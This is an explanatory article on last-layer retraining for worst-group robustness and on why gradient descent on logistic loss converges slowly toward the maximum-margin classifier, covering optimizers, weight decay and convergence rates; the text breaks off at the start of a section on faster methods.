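# Does gradient descent on a held-out set converge to the maximum-margin classifier, and does that convergence matter for robustness?

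## What is last-layer retraining, and why was the maximum margin thought to explain it?

Last-layer retraining is a way to fix, with little compute, a neural network that classifies well on average but badly on some small part of its data. An engineer keeps everything the network has learned except its final layer, then fits a new final layer on examples the network has not seen. The new layer is a linear classifier, so the older theory of linear classifiers applies to it. According to a well-known theorem, gradient descent (the standard training method, which lowers the error through many small changes to the weights) moves such a classifier toward the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Some researchers suspected that this was why retraining works. Their explanation requires that training get close to the maximum-margin classifier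 in practice, and that this classifier do well on the small part of the data.

### Small groups and spurious features

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to demonstrate the problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They placed birds from one photo collection on backgrounds from another, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most backgrounds match the bird. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Another 184 show landbirds on water, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 images correctly, or 95%, but would get all 56 images of waterbirds on land wrong.

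Real networks fail in a milder way. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, until it labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones. On new images, it was right 97.3% of the time on average but 60.0% of the time on its worst group, so what it learned from the rare images did not carry over.

The training that produced this network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the weights that minimise the average loss over the training set, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The bird itself is a core feature, meaning that it determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, which only happens to go with the label in the training data. A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy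 is the lowest test accuracy over the groups,

min over groups g of P(h(x) = y | g),

where h is the classifier, x the input and y its true label. Worst-group error is one minus that. "Robustness" here means high worst-group accuracy. Resistance to adversarial perturbations, the tiny deliberate changes to an image that fool a classifier, is a separate subject.

Three more datasets usually appear alongside Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and CivilComments contains online comments. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The group sizes below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

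| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | land or water background | 4,795 | waterbirds on land: 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | blond men: 1,387 (0.9%) |
| CivilComments | toxic or neutral | mention of an identity such as race, gender or religion | 269,038 | toxic, no identity mentioned: 12,731 (4.7%) |
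| MultiNLI | contradiction, entailment or neither | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | entailment with negation: 1,521 (0.7%) |

The smallest group is not always the one with the worst accuracy. On CivilComments, ERM did worst on toxic comments that mention an identity, which are somewhat more common than toxic comments that don't. Two other differences between the datasets matter later. MultiNLI is the only one of the four whose labels are about equally common to begin with. Waterbirds is the only one whose validation set (labelled data set aside for tuning) has a different mix of groups from its training set. Within each class in that validation set, half the birds are on land and half on water, so retraining on it gives better-balanced groups even without deliberate rebalancing.

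Worst-group accuracy can also depend on very few images. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 88% on that group has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

### How the repair works

In a network of this kind, a long stack of layers turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of those features. Many earlier papers attributed failures like the one on Waterbirds to the layers that compute the features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the problem lies mostly in the final layer.

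They trained a network on Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, then tested it on birds against a plain grey background, where that accuracy rose to 93.7%. A network trained without any minority images went from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. So the networks had learned the bird's features, but the final layer gave too much weight to the background. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which presumably helped. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in small networks trained from scratch on synthetic images, except where the spurious feature matched the label perfectly and the core feature was far harder to learn.

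Last-layer retraining starts with a network trained by ERM as usual. It discards the last layer and freezes the rest. The frozen layers then compute a feature vector for each example in a held-out set, meaning labelled data that wasn't used to train the features. Ordinary logistic regression fits a new linear layer that predicts the labels from these vectors. This takes minutes, while retraining the full network can take far longer.

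The original version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), requires all groups in the held-out set to be the same size. Kirichenko and colleagues kept every validation example from the smallest group and randomly discarded examples from the others until the sizes matched. On Waterbirds that leaves 133 images per group. They fitted the last layer on ten such subsets and averaged the weights. They also added an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, because the held-out set was small compared with the number of features.

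DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data and so mostly reflects the large groups, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. In 2022, DFR's worst-group accuracy was about level with that of group distributionally robust optimisation (91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA), which trains the whole network against its worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

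Plain ERM scored 74.9% on the worst Waterbirds group here and 60.0% in the earlier experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, which used the same kind of network. Training details can change the baseline that much, so a gain is meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper.

Researchers still use the method. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) count DFR among the state-of-the-art last-layer methods, and test on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a group-balanced last layer to each of several saved versions of a network to decide which version to deploy.

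### The "free lunch"

DFR may work because the background no longer predicts the label in a group-balanced held-out set, so putting weight on the background no longer lowers the loss. But this doesn't explain why some of the gains remained when LaBonte and colleagues removed the group balance.

LaBonte and colleagues split the training data at random into 95% and 5%, trained a network on the larger piece, and retrained its last layer on the smaller one. Compared with a network trained on all of the data without last-layer retraining, this improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments by up to 17%. It did worse on MultiNLI, perhaps because the network there still needed the held-out data for its initial training. They called the method a "free lunch" because it used no extra data and no group labels, even for tuning.

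The result is strange because the 5% is a random sample of the same data, with the same shortage of small groups. When the split uses only the Waterbirds training set, the 5% comes to about 240 images, and on average fewer than three of them show waterbirds on land. So few images seem unlikely to teach a classifier to ignore the background. LaBonte and colleagues called the result "surprising and unexplained" and left the explanation to others.

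That experiment, however, used class balancing at every stage, meaning that training drew each label equally often without regard to group. In a separate experiment, LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on half the validation set, with and without class balancing, and compared both with class-balanced ERM on the training and held-out data combined. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

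| Dataset | Class-balanced ERM | Retraining, no class balancing | Retraining, class-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 88.0% | 92.6% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 41.9% | 73.7% |
| CivilComments | 61.4% | 57.6% | 80.4% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.6% | 64.7% |

Without class balancing, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy on every dataset except Waterbirds, whose validation set is unusually well balanced. An explanation therefore only needs to show why class-balanced retraining often helps even when the groups within each class remain imbalanced.

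### The maximum margin

One possible advantage of a random 5% of the data over the other 95% is that the network has not trained on it. Explaining why this might help requires a few facts about linear classifiers.

Write the label y as +1 or −1 and the features of an example as a vector x. A linear classifier computes w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant, and predicts by the sign. The number u = y(w·x + b) is then positive exactly when the prediction is right. The logistic loss on that example is

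ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)),

which is 0.69 at u = 0, 0.13 at u = 2 and 0.007 at u = 5. It keeps falling and never reaches zero.

Data are linearly separable if some linear classifier labels all of them correctly. A held-out set with fewer examples than features is almost always separable. On separable data the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling w and b in any classifier that separates the data lowers the loss without moving the boundary. Many boundaries separate the data, so the loss alone does not determine which one training will approach. That depends on the training algorithm, and its tendency to reach one solution among many that fit equally well is called implicit bias.

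The margin of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest correctly classified training point, with the weights scaled to unit length. The maximum-margin classifier, also called the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), is the separating classifier with the largest margin. It solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The constraint keeps every point at least 1/‖w‖ away from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the widest gap.

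If red and blue pins are stuck in a board and a rubber band is stretched around each colour, the maximum-margin boundary cuts the shortest line between the two bands in half at a right angle. Adding a thousand pins inside a band would not move the boundary, but adding one outside it might. This appeals to someone worried about small groups because the boundary depends only on where the outermost examples lie, whereas ERM minimises an average in which a group counts in proportion to its size.

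### The hypothesis

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) combines these pieces into a four-step hypothesis about the free lunch, then tests it.

1. **The training features collapse.** Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets, well past the point where training error vanishes. The features of all the images in a class drew together toward a single point, the class mean. They named this neural collapse. Their classes were equal in size and they did not study groups, so the next step belongs to Hill and colleagues: when groups are unequal, the largest group in each class dominates the class mean, and a classifier built on such means comes out biased.

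2. **The held-out features do not collapse.** Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found collapse on the training set in many settings but not on test data. They also gave a reason to expect this. If new images always landed on the point for their correct class, whatever the size of the training set, a network trained on ten examples would already contain a perfect classifier, or as near to one as the data allow.

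3. **Gradient descent on the held-out features finds the maximum margin.** Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens on separable data as the number of steps goes to infinity.

4. **The maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature.** Here Hill and colleagues drew on Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, who connected the maximum-margin classifier to the best possible worst-group error under certain conditions on the data. Hill and colleagues were careful to say only that it "might" be more robust.

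A toy example using the Waterbirds counts shows how this explanation is supposed to work. Give each image two features, one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). The four groups sit at the corners of a square. Collapse replaces every image in a class with the class average. For waterbirds, 1,057 images at (1, 1) and 56 at (1, −1) average to (1, 0.90). Landbirds average to (−1, −0.90). The boundary halfway between those two points gives the background nine-tenths of the weight it gives the bird. Suppose new images are not collapsed and fall at the corners. The two majority groups are 1.41 from the boundary and the two minority groups only 0.07, so a little noise is enough to put many minority images on the wrong side.

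When we next retrain on the corners themselves, each class occupies two corners that form one side of the square, and the maximum-margin boundary runs midway between these two opposite sides. The boundary gives the background no weight, and all four groups lie at distance 1 from it. Group sizes don't affect it, as long as each corner has at least one example. If real features behaved like this, three waterbirds on land might be enough after all.

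The toy example is constructed to give this result. Real features are noisy, there are far more than two of them, and three noisy examples do not locate a corner very accurately.

The first two links are meant to explain why a held-out set should behave differently from the training set. The last two could hold even if those failed, since gradient descent can separate features that never collapsed. They concern the margin more directly and apply to any linear layer trained on a separable held-out set. The main questions are therefore whether training gets near the maximum-margin classifier in a realistic number of steps, and whether small groups would be better off if it did. DFR in its original form is a poor test of this because its ℓ1 penalty takes it outside the theorem. Hill and colleagues instead retrained without a penalty, using stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step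 from a small batch of examples. They held out a fifth of the training data for Waterbirds and half the validation set for each of the other three datasets.

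## Why does gradient descent on the logistic loss turn toward the maximum margin?

The explanation that Hill and colleagues tested depends on gradient descent finding the maximum-margin classifier, even though the logistic loss contains no term for the margin. Soudry and colleagues proved that this happens on separable data. Roughly, the loss on an example shrinks exponentially as the example gets further from the boundary. After enough training, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the few examples closest to the boundary, which determine the maximum margin.

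### The theorem

Two simplifications keep the notation short. Leave out the constant b for now, and multiply the features of every example labelled −1 by −1. A classifier w is then right about example n exactly when w·x_n > 0, and the total loss is

L(w) = Σ_n ℓ(w·x_n).

Gradient descent starts from some w(0) and repeats

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. The theorem has four conditions:

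- The data are linearly separable.
- The loss ℓ is positive, decreases toward zero, and is smooth, meaning that its slope changes no faster than some fixed rate β. For the logistic loss, β is 1/4.
- The loss has an exponential tail: for large u, its slope is very close to −e^(−u).
- The step size is below 2/(βσ²), where σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix (the most by which that matrix can stretch a vector).

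The starting point can be anything. Under these conditions,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier, which in this notation is the shortest w with w·x_n ≥ 1 for every n.

The residual ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost every dataset it stays bounded. The exceptions have probability zero if the features come from a continuous distribution. Either way, log t grows faster than ρ(t), so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The weights themselves never converge, but only their direction determines which side of the boundary an example falls on.

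For last-layer retraining with the logistic loss, the limit is therefore the same whether the engineer starts from zero or from the network's old last layer. With a squared loss, the starting point can change the limit. The number of copies of an example in the held-out set and its weight in the loss also don't change the logistic limit, because they affect only ρ(t).

The theorem applies to a single linear layer on fixed features, which is what last-layer retraining trains. Results for several layers trained together are much more complicated. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies stacks of linear layers trained jointly with the features beneath them. Training these stacks also leads to a margin problem, but with three or more layers and four or more classes, that problem has several local optima, and training may end at any of them.

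### Why it is true

Consider first why the weights never settle. Let w* be any classifier that separates the data. The slope ℓ′ is negative everywhere and w*·x_n is positive for every example, so at every finite w

w*·∇L(w) = Σ_n ℓ′(w·x_n)(w*·x_n) < 0.

The gradient is therefore never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with a small enough step always drives the gradient of a smooth, positive loss toward zero. Here that can happen only if every w·x_n goes to infinity, where the slope of the loss vanishes. So the weights grow without bound, the loss goes to zero, and every training example is eventually classified correctly.

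The direction depends on how quickly the slopes vanish. For large u the slope is about −e^(−u), so each step adds approximately

η Σ_n e^(−w·x_n) x_n

to the weights. Suppose the direction settles down, so that w is roughly g·v for a fixed v and a growing number g. An example with v·x_n = 1 then enters this sum with weight e^(−g), and an example with v·x_n = 1.5 enters with weight e^(−1.5g). At g = 10 the nearer example counts 148 times as much as the further one, and at g = 20 it counts 22,000 times as much.

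In the limit only the examples nearest the boundary contribute. These are the support vectors. From then on, training adds only positive multiples of support vectors to the weights, and since the weights grow forever, these additions swamp whatever was there before. Rescale the limit so that the nearest examples have a product of exactly 1 with it. Then

ŵ = Σ_n α_n x_n, with every α_n ≥ 0, and α_n = 0 unless ŵ·x_n = 1.

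These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a constrained optimum, applied to the SVM problem. It takes only a line or two to see why they are enough. Let w be any other classifier that satisfies w·x_n ≥ 1 for every n. Then

w·ŵ = Σ_n α_n (w·x_n) ≥ Σ_n α_n = Σ_n α_n (ŵ·x_n) = ‖ŵ‖².

Since w·ŵ is at most ‖w‖‖ŵ‖, w is at least as long as ŵ. No shorter vector satisfies the constraints, so ŵ has the largest margin.

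The logarithm comes from the same exponential. If w = ŵ log t, the slope of the loss at a support vector has size e^(−log t) = 1/t, so the next step is proportional to 1/t, which is about how much log t increases when t goes up by one.

This sketch assumes that the direction converges, which is part of what needs proof. Soudry and colleagues avoided the assumption by substituting ŵ log t into the update rule and tracking the remainder. Except on the degenerate datasets, the length of the remainder grows at step t by at most a constant times t^(−ν) for some ν greater than 1, so its total growth is finite.

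The argument depends on how fast the slope of the loss shrinks. If it shrank like 1/u² instead of e^(−u), an example at distance 1 would count 2.25 times as much as one at distance 1.5 however large the weights became, so the more distant examples would keep influencing the solution. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended the result to a large family of losses whose slopes vanish faster than any power of u, and showed that it fails for polynomial tails. They also pointed out that it generally fails for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), which is the loss usually associated with SVMs. The hinge loss is zero once every example has u ≥ 1, so gradient descent stops at a finite solution that depends on where it started.

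### A worked example

Soudry and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 16 points in the plane. Four of them lie on the margin: (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1, and their mirror images (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) with label −1. Multiplying the negative examples by −1 puts them on top of the positive ones, which leaves two distinct support vectors. The other 12 points are further from the boundary and have no effect on the limit.

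The solution is ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), and it is easy to check by hand:

- ŵ·(0.5, 1.5) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1
- ŵ·(1.5, 0.5) = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1
- ¼(0.5, 1.5) + ¼(1.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)

Both support vectors meet their constraint exactly, and ŵ is a combination of them with positive coefficients, so the optimality conditions hold. The length of ŵ is √0.5, so the margin is 1/√0.5 = √2, or about 1.41.

The classifier (1, 0), which uses only the first feature, also gets the four points right, but its margin is only 0.5. If gradient descent is at the weights (10, 0), their dot products with the support vectors (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) are 5 and 15, so the first vector counts e^10, or about 22,000, times as much as the second in the next step. That step adds a multiple of almost exactly (0.5, 1.5), which increases the second weight three times as much as the first. The direction of the weights turns toward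 the diagonal and keeps turning until the two support vectors are equally far from the boundary.

### Intercepts and more than two classes

Most real classifiers have an intercept b, which is usually treated as the weight of an extra feature that equals 1 for every example. The theorem applies to these extended vectors, but the solution then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas an ordinary SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone.

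Gradient descent and the ordinary SVM can favor different boundaries. Take one feature, with a positive example at 5 and a negative example at −1. The ordinary SVM puts the boundary halfway between them, at 2, with w = 1/3 and b = −2/3, so w² + b² is 0.56. Setting w = 0.5 and b = −0.5 also satisfies both margin constraints and lowers w² + b² to 0.50. Gradient descent therefore moves toward this second solution, whose boundary is at 1, twice as far from the positive example as from the negative one.

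A larger constant feature reduces the penalty on the intercept. With 10 in place of 1, the penalty falls to b²/100, and the boundary in this example returns to 2. Anyone who compares a retrained layer with the output of an SVM program should check that both treat the intercept in the same way. If they don't, part of the difference may come from the intercept rather than from incomplete training.

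With K classes, the last layer has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which generalises the logistic loss. Soudry and colleagues proved that for almost every separable dataset, gradient descent on it converges in direction to the solution of a multi-class SVM:

minimise Σ_k ‖w_k‖² subject to w_y·x_n ≥ w_k·x_n + 1 for every example n and every wrong class k,

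where y is the correct class of example n. With two classes, the solution has w_1 = −w_2, and the boundary is the same as in the binary problem. So the theorem also applies to a two-class network with two outputs, and to the three labels of MultiNLI.

### Which optimisers share the limit

In practice few people train with plain gradient descent. Hill and colleagues, for example, used stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With a fixed step size, SGD normally keeps fluctuating around the optimum because different batches push the weights in different directions. On separable data the fluctuations shrink to zero because each example's gradient goes to zero as the weights grow. Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that with a small enough fixed step size, the direction of the weights converges to the same ŵ, whether batches are sampled with replacement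 or taken from complete passes through the data.

Momentum, which makes each step depend on a running average of past gradients, doesn't change the limit either. In *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) proved this for both full-batch and stochastic training. The loss can rise from one step to the next under momentum, so they tracked the loss plus a term for the squared length of the last step. That sum never increases in the full-batch case.

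Unlike gradient descent, the very common optimiser Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so every weight moves by about the same amount per step however large its gradient is. Soudry and colleagues had already seen the consequence in an experiment where they multiplied the second coordinate of every point in their example by 20 and trained with both methods. Gradient descent approached the maximum-margin classifier, but Adam had not after two million passes through the data.

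Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, found that full-batch Adam also maximises a margin, but one that measures the size of w by its largest absolute weight (the max-norm, written ‖w‖_∞) rather than its Euclidean length. The two support vectors from the worked example, stretched in the same way, are (0.5, 30) and (1.5, 10). For these two points alone, the Euclidean maximum-margin direction is (0.15, 1), which relies mostly on the second feature, while the max-norm direction is (1, 1). Once one weight has reached the maximum, raising the other to match it does not increase the max-norm, so Adam uses both features fully.

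The two limits can agree. In the toy version of Waterbirds, both give the background a weight of zero. But real features vary a lot in scale and number, so we have no reason to expect the limits to agree on real data.

Zhang and colleagues' result seems to contradict one by Wang and colleagues, who proved that full-batch Adam reaches the Euclidean maximum margin. The results differ because Wang and colleagues included ε, a tiny number that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero (10^(−8) by default in PyTorch), and Zhang and colleagues left it out. When ε is included, the gradients eventually become much smaller than it. Adam then divides by nearly the same number for every weight, which turns it into gradient descent with momentum.

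Adam can take a very long time to turn toward the Euclidean maximum margin. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that, for small ε and a step size decreasing like 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε). For the PyTorch default, this square is only about 340. But the classifier is still close to the max-norm solution at that point. Turning it requires moving the weights a distance comparable to their current length, and the steps are by then so small that the number needed grows like a power of 1/ε. The paper does not determine the power, so the result doesn't give a definite number of steps. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) saw the same two phases, max-norm and then Euclidean, in the multi-class experiments of *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest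 Descent in Multiclass Classification*, and judged that the Euclidean phase arrives only after unrealistically long training. For practical purposes, full-batch Adam is therefore best treated as a max-norm method.

Small batches complicate this again. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam without ε when it processes one example at a time. The paper constructs datasets in which all the features of any one example have the same absolute value, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Adam's denominator is then the same for every weight, and Adam provably converges to the Euclidean maximum margin. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, it converged to a third direction, closer to the Euclidean solution than to the max-norm one. In general, the limit depends on the data, and theory currently gives no simple description of what a last layer retrained with Adam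 on small batches converges to.

Muon, a newer optimiser popular for training language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes all the singular values of each update equal. For a binary classifier with a single weight vector, this only rescales the gradient, so Muon is relevant here only when there are several outputs. Fan and colleagues proved that an exact version of these updates, without momentum, maximises a margin based on the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix.

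However, the software only approximates this operation, using five rounds of a polynomial formula and its own small constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these approximations restore the same limit as gradient descent. This happens because, much as with Adam, the update becomes nearly proportional to the gradient once the gradient is far smaller than the constant. I would not rely on this result for practical training, though.

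The proof for the logistic loss needs a step size of at most 4ε/(R²u), where ε is Muon's constant, R is the length of the longest example, and u is the largest factor by which the polynomial rounds can amplify their input. At the standard settings, ε is 10^(−7) and u is at least 480, so for examples of length 1 the step size would have to be below one billionth.

### When the data are not separable

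A held-out set with more examples than features may not be separable. In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) describe what gradient descent does on any dataset. They divide the examples into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some direction classifies it correctly without putting any other example on the wrong side, although other examples may lie exactly on the boundary. Any direction that classifies one of the remaining examples correctly misclassifies another.

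On the conflicting examples the loss has an ordinary finite minimum, v̄. On the separable part there is a maximum-margin direction, ū, chosen from the directions that leave the scores of the conflicting examples unchanged. Gradient descent ends up following the ray

v̄ + r·ū, with r growing forever.

For example, suppose four examples have the features (0, 1), and three of them are positive and one is negative. Add a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). No classifier can get all four examples at (0, 1) right, so the second weight settles at log 3, or about 1.10, which gives them a 75% predicted probability of being positive. The first weight grows without limit because the two examples it affects are separable. The direction of the weights therefore converges to (1, 0), the maximum-margin direction for those two examples.

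If every example conflicts with others, the separable part of the data is empty and the solution has no maximum-margin component. The loss then has a single finite minimum, the usual logistic regression solution. Any optimiser that reaches it finds the same classifier, so implicit bias no longer affects the result. Every example influences this solution, including those far from the boundary, and a large group influences it more than a small one.

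Mixed cases like the small example are unusual with continuous features, because too few examples lie exactly on a common boundary to conflict with one another. The data are then almost surely either entirely separable or entirely conflicting. Mixed cases are more likely when many features are exactly zero, as with word counts.

### Weight decay

Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, so that training minimises

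average loss + λ‖w‖².

For any λ above zero, this regularized loss has a finite minimum, because as the weights grow, the penalty eventually increases by more than the logistic loss decreases. The direction of that minimum is generally not the maximum-margin direction. As Soudry and colleagues recount, Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004 that it approaches the maximum-margin direction only as λ goes to zero.

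The toy version of Waterbirds shows how gradual the approach to the maximum margin can be. Multiplying each image's features by its label puts the 4,555 majority images at (1, 1) and the 240 minority images at (1, −1), where the first feature is the bird and the second is the background. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Solving the penalised problem without an intercept gives the following weights.

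| Penalty λ | Bird weight | Background weight | Background ÷ bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | near 0 | near 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.25 | 1.07 | 0.48 |
| 0.0001 | 5.93 | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.000001 | 10.00 | 1.34 | 0.13 |
| approaching 0 | grows without bound | approaches 1.47 | approaches 0 |

With a very large penalty, the background gets nine-tenths as much weight as the bird, the same ratio as in the classifier built on collapsed class means. As the penalty shrinks, the background weight rises slightly, toward half the logarithm of 4,555/240, and becomes unimportant only because the bird weight outgrows it. Gradient descent without a penalty does the same thing: the background weight, which is part of ρ(t), settles at 1.47 while the bird weight keeps growing like log t.

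This similarity between training for longer and penalising less is quite general. Ji and Telgarsky compared w(t), the weight vector after t steps of gradient descent, with that of the lowest-loss classifier whose weight vector is no longer than w(t), and proved that both approach the same direction. Ji, Dudík and colleagues extended the connection to other losses in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020).

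Both the type and the size of the penalty matter. Rosset and colleagues' result also covers the ℓ1 penalty, which the original version of DFR uses and which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. As that penalty goes to zero, the classifier approaches the one with the maximum margin when the size of w is measured by that sum. This tends to concentrate the weight on a few features. For the stretched points (0.5, 30) and (1.5, 10), the resulting direction is (0, 1), which ignores the first feature.

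## How slow is the convergence, and can it be sped up?

The weights after t steps are ŵ log t + ρ(t), so the error in their direction shrinks only about as fast as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues used this to work out how fast several quantities go to zero.

| Quantity | Rate |
|---|---|
| Training loss | 1/t |
| Margin gap (maximum margin minus current margin) | 1/log t |
| Directional error (distance between w(t) and ŵ, each scaled to unit length) | 1/log t for almost every dataset, (log log t)/log t at worst |
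| One minus the cosine of the angle between w(t) and ŵ | the square of the rate for directional error |

Small values in the last row are easy to misread as convergence, because one minus the cosine is half the square of the directional error. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a directional error of 0.14.

A dataset with a single example shows that gradient descent can be this slow. With the example at (1, 0), the exponential loss e^(−u), and very small steps, the first weight grows like log t. The second weight never changes, because the example's second feature is zero. If the second weight starts at 1, the directional error is about 1/log t.

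Something similar happens in last-layer retraining, where every gradient is a weighted sum of held-out examples. With fewer examples than features, some directions are orthogonal to every example, and training never changes the old last layer's components in those directions. Starting from zero has the same limit but avoids this source of error.

The convergence rate also depends on the number of examples. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proves that with the exponential loss and a fixed step size, the directional error after t steps on n examples is at most of order log n / log t. It also constructs a dataset where the error is that large. One example is at (0.1, 0) and the other n − 1 are at (0.2, 0.2). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), and the example at (0.1, 0) is the only support vector. But the other examples dominate the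 early gradients and push the second weight up to at least log(n/2), and no later step reduces it.

Switching to a different loss would not speed up convergence. Nacson and colleagues compared a broad family of losses and found that, with a fixed step size, losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, give the best convergence rate. The result somewhat surprised them, and they had no intuitive explanation for it.

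### What a logarithmic rate means in practice

Halving an error of 1/log t requires squaring the number of steps, because log(t²) = 2 log t. The error after a million steps is half the error after 1,000 steps, and reducing it to a quarter takes a trillion steps.

The toy version of Waterbirds is simple enough to solve almost exactly. The table shows gradient descent on the average logistic loss, starting from zero with a step size of 1. The largest possible margin is 1.

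| Steps | Training loss | Directional error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.055 | 0.94 |

At ten thousand steps per second, reaching the last row would take about three years. In single precision, the number format commonly used in training, gradient descent would never reach it, because a weight near 14 can only change in increments of about one millionth. The steps in this example have size 1/t, so after roughly two million of them each update rounds to zero. The bird weight then stops growing, with the directional error still near 0.11.

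A larger fixed step size doesn't speed up convergence much. When the steps are small, making them 1,000 times larger has about the same effect as taking 1,000 times as many, which adds 6.9 to log t. The theorem also requires the step size to stay below a limit, which is about 4.2 in this example. Above that limit, the loss can rise from one step to the next and the theorem no longer applies.

### Training on after the training error reaches zero

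Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network without regularisation for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their 2018 results look roughly like what the theory predicts, although the theorem doesn't cover a network whose features are still changing.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
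|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter. This is possible because the loss depends on the length of the weights and the error doesn't. Suppose a classifier gets nine validation examples right and one wrong, all at distance 0.5 from the boundary. If the weights have length 5, the average logistic loss is 0.33. If their length doubles to 10, the predictions stay the same but the average loss rises to 0.51, because the loss on the wrong example rises from 2.6 to 5.0 while the loss on each correct one falls only from 0.08 to 0.01.

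On separable training data the weights grow like log t, so the validation loss eventually grows like log t too if the maximum-margin classifier gets at least one validation example wrong. Someone who stops training when the validation loss starts to rise may stop while the classifier is still improving. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error instead, and not treating a flat training loss as a sign that training is finished. This advice is for people who only need the predicted labels. The rising loss is a problem for anyone who uses the predicted probabilities, because the classifier is becoming increasingly confident in its mistakes.

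However, I don't think we can learn much about the value of the margin from the experiment. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 400 epochs, before the network had fitted every training image. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when the training error was zero, the validation error hardly changed.

### Faster methods

Gradient descent slows down because its steps shrink along with the loss. The obvious remedy is to divide the gradient by the loss:

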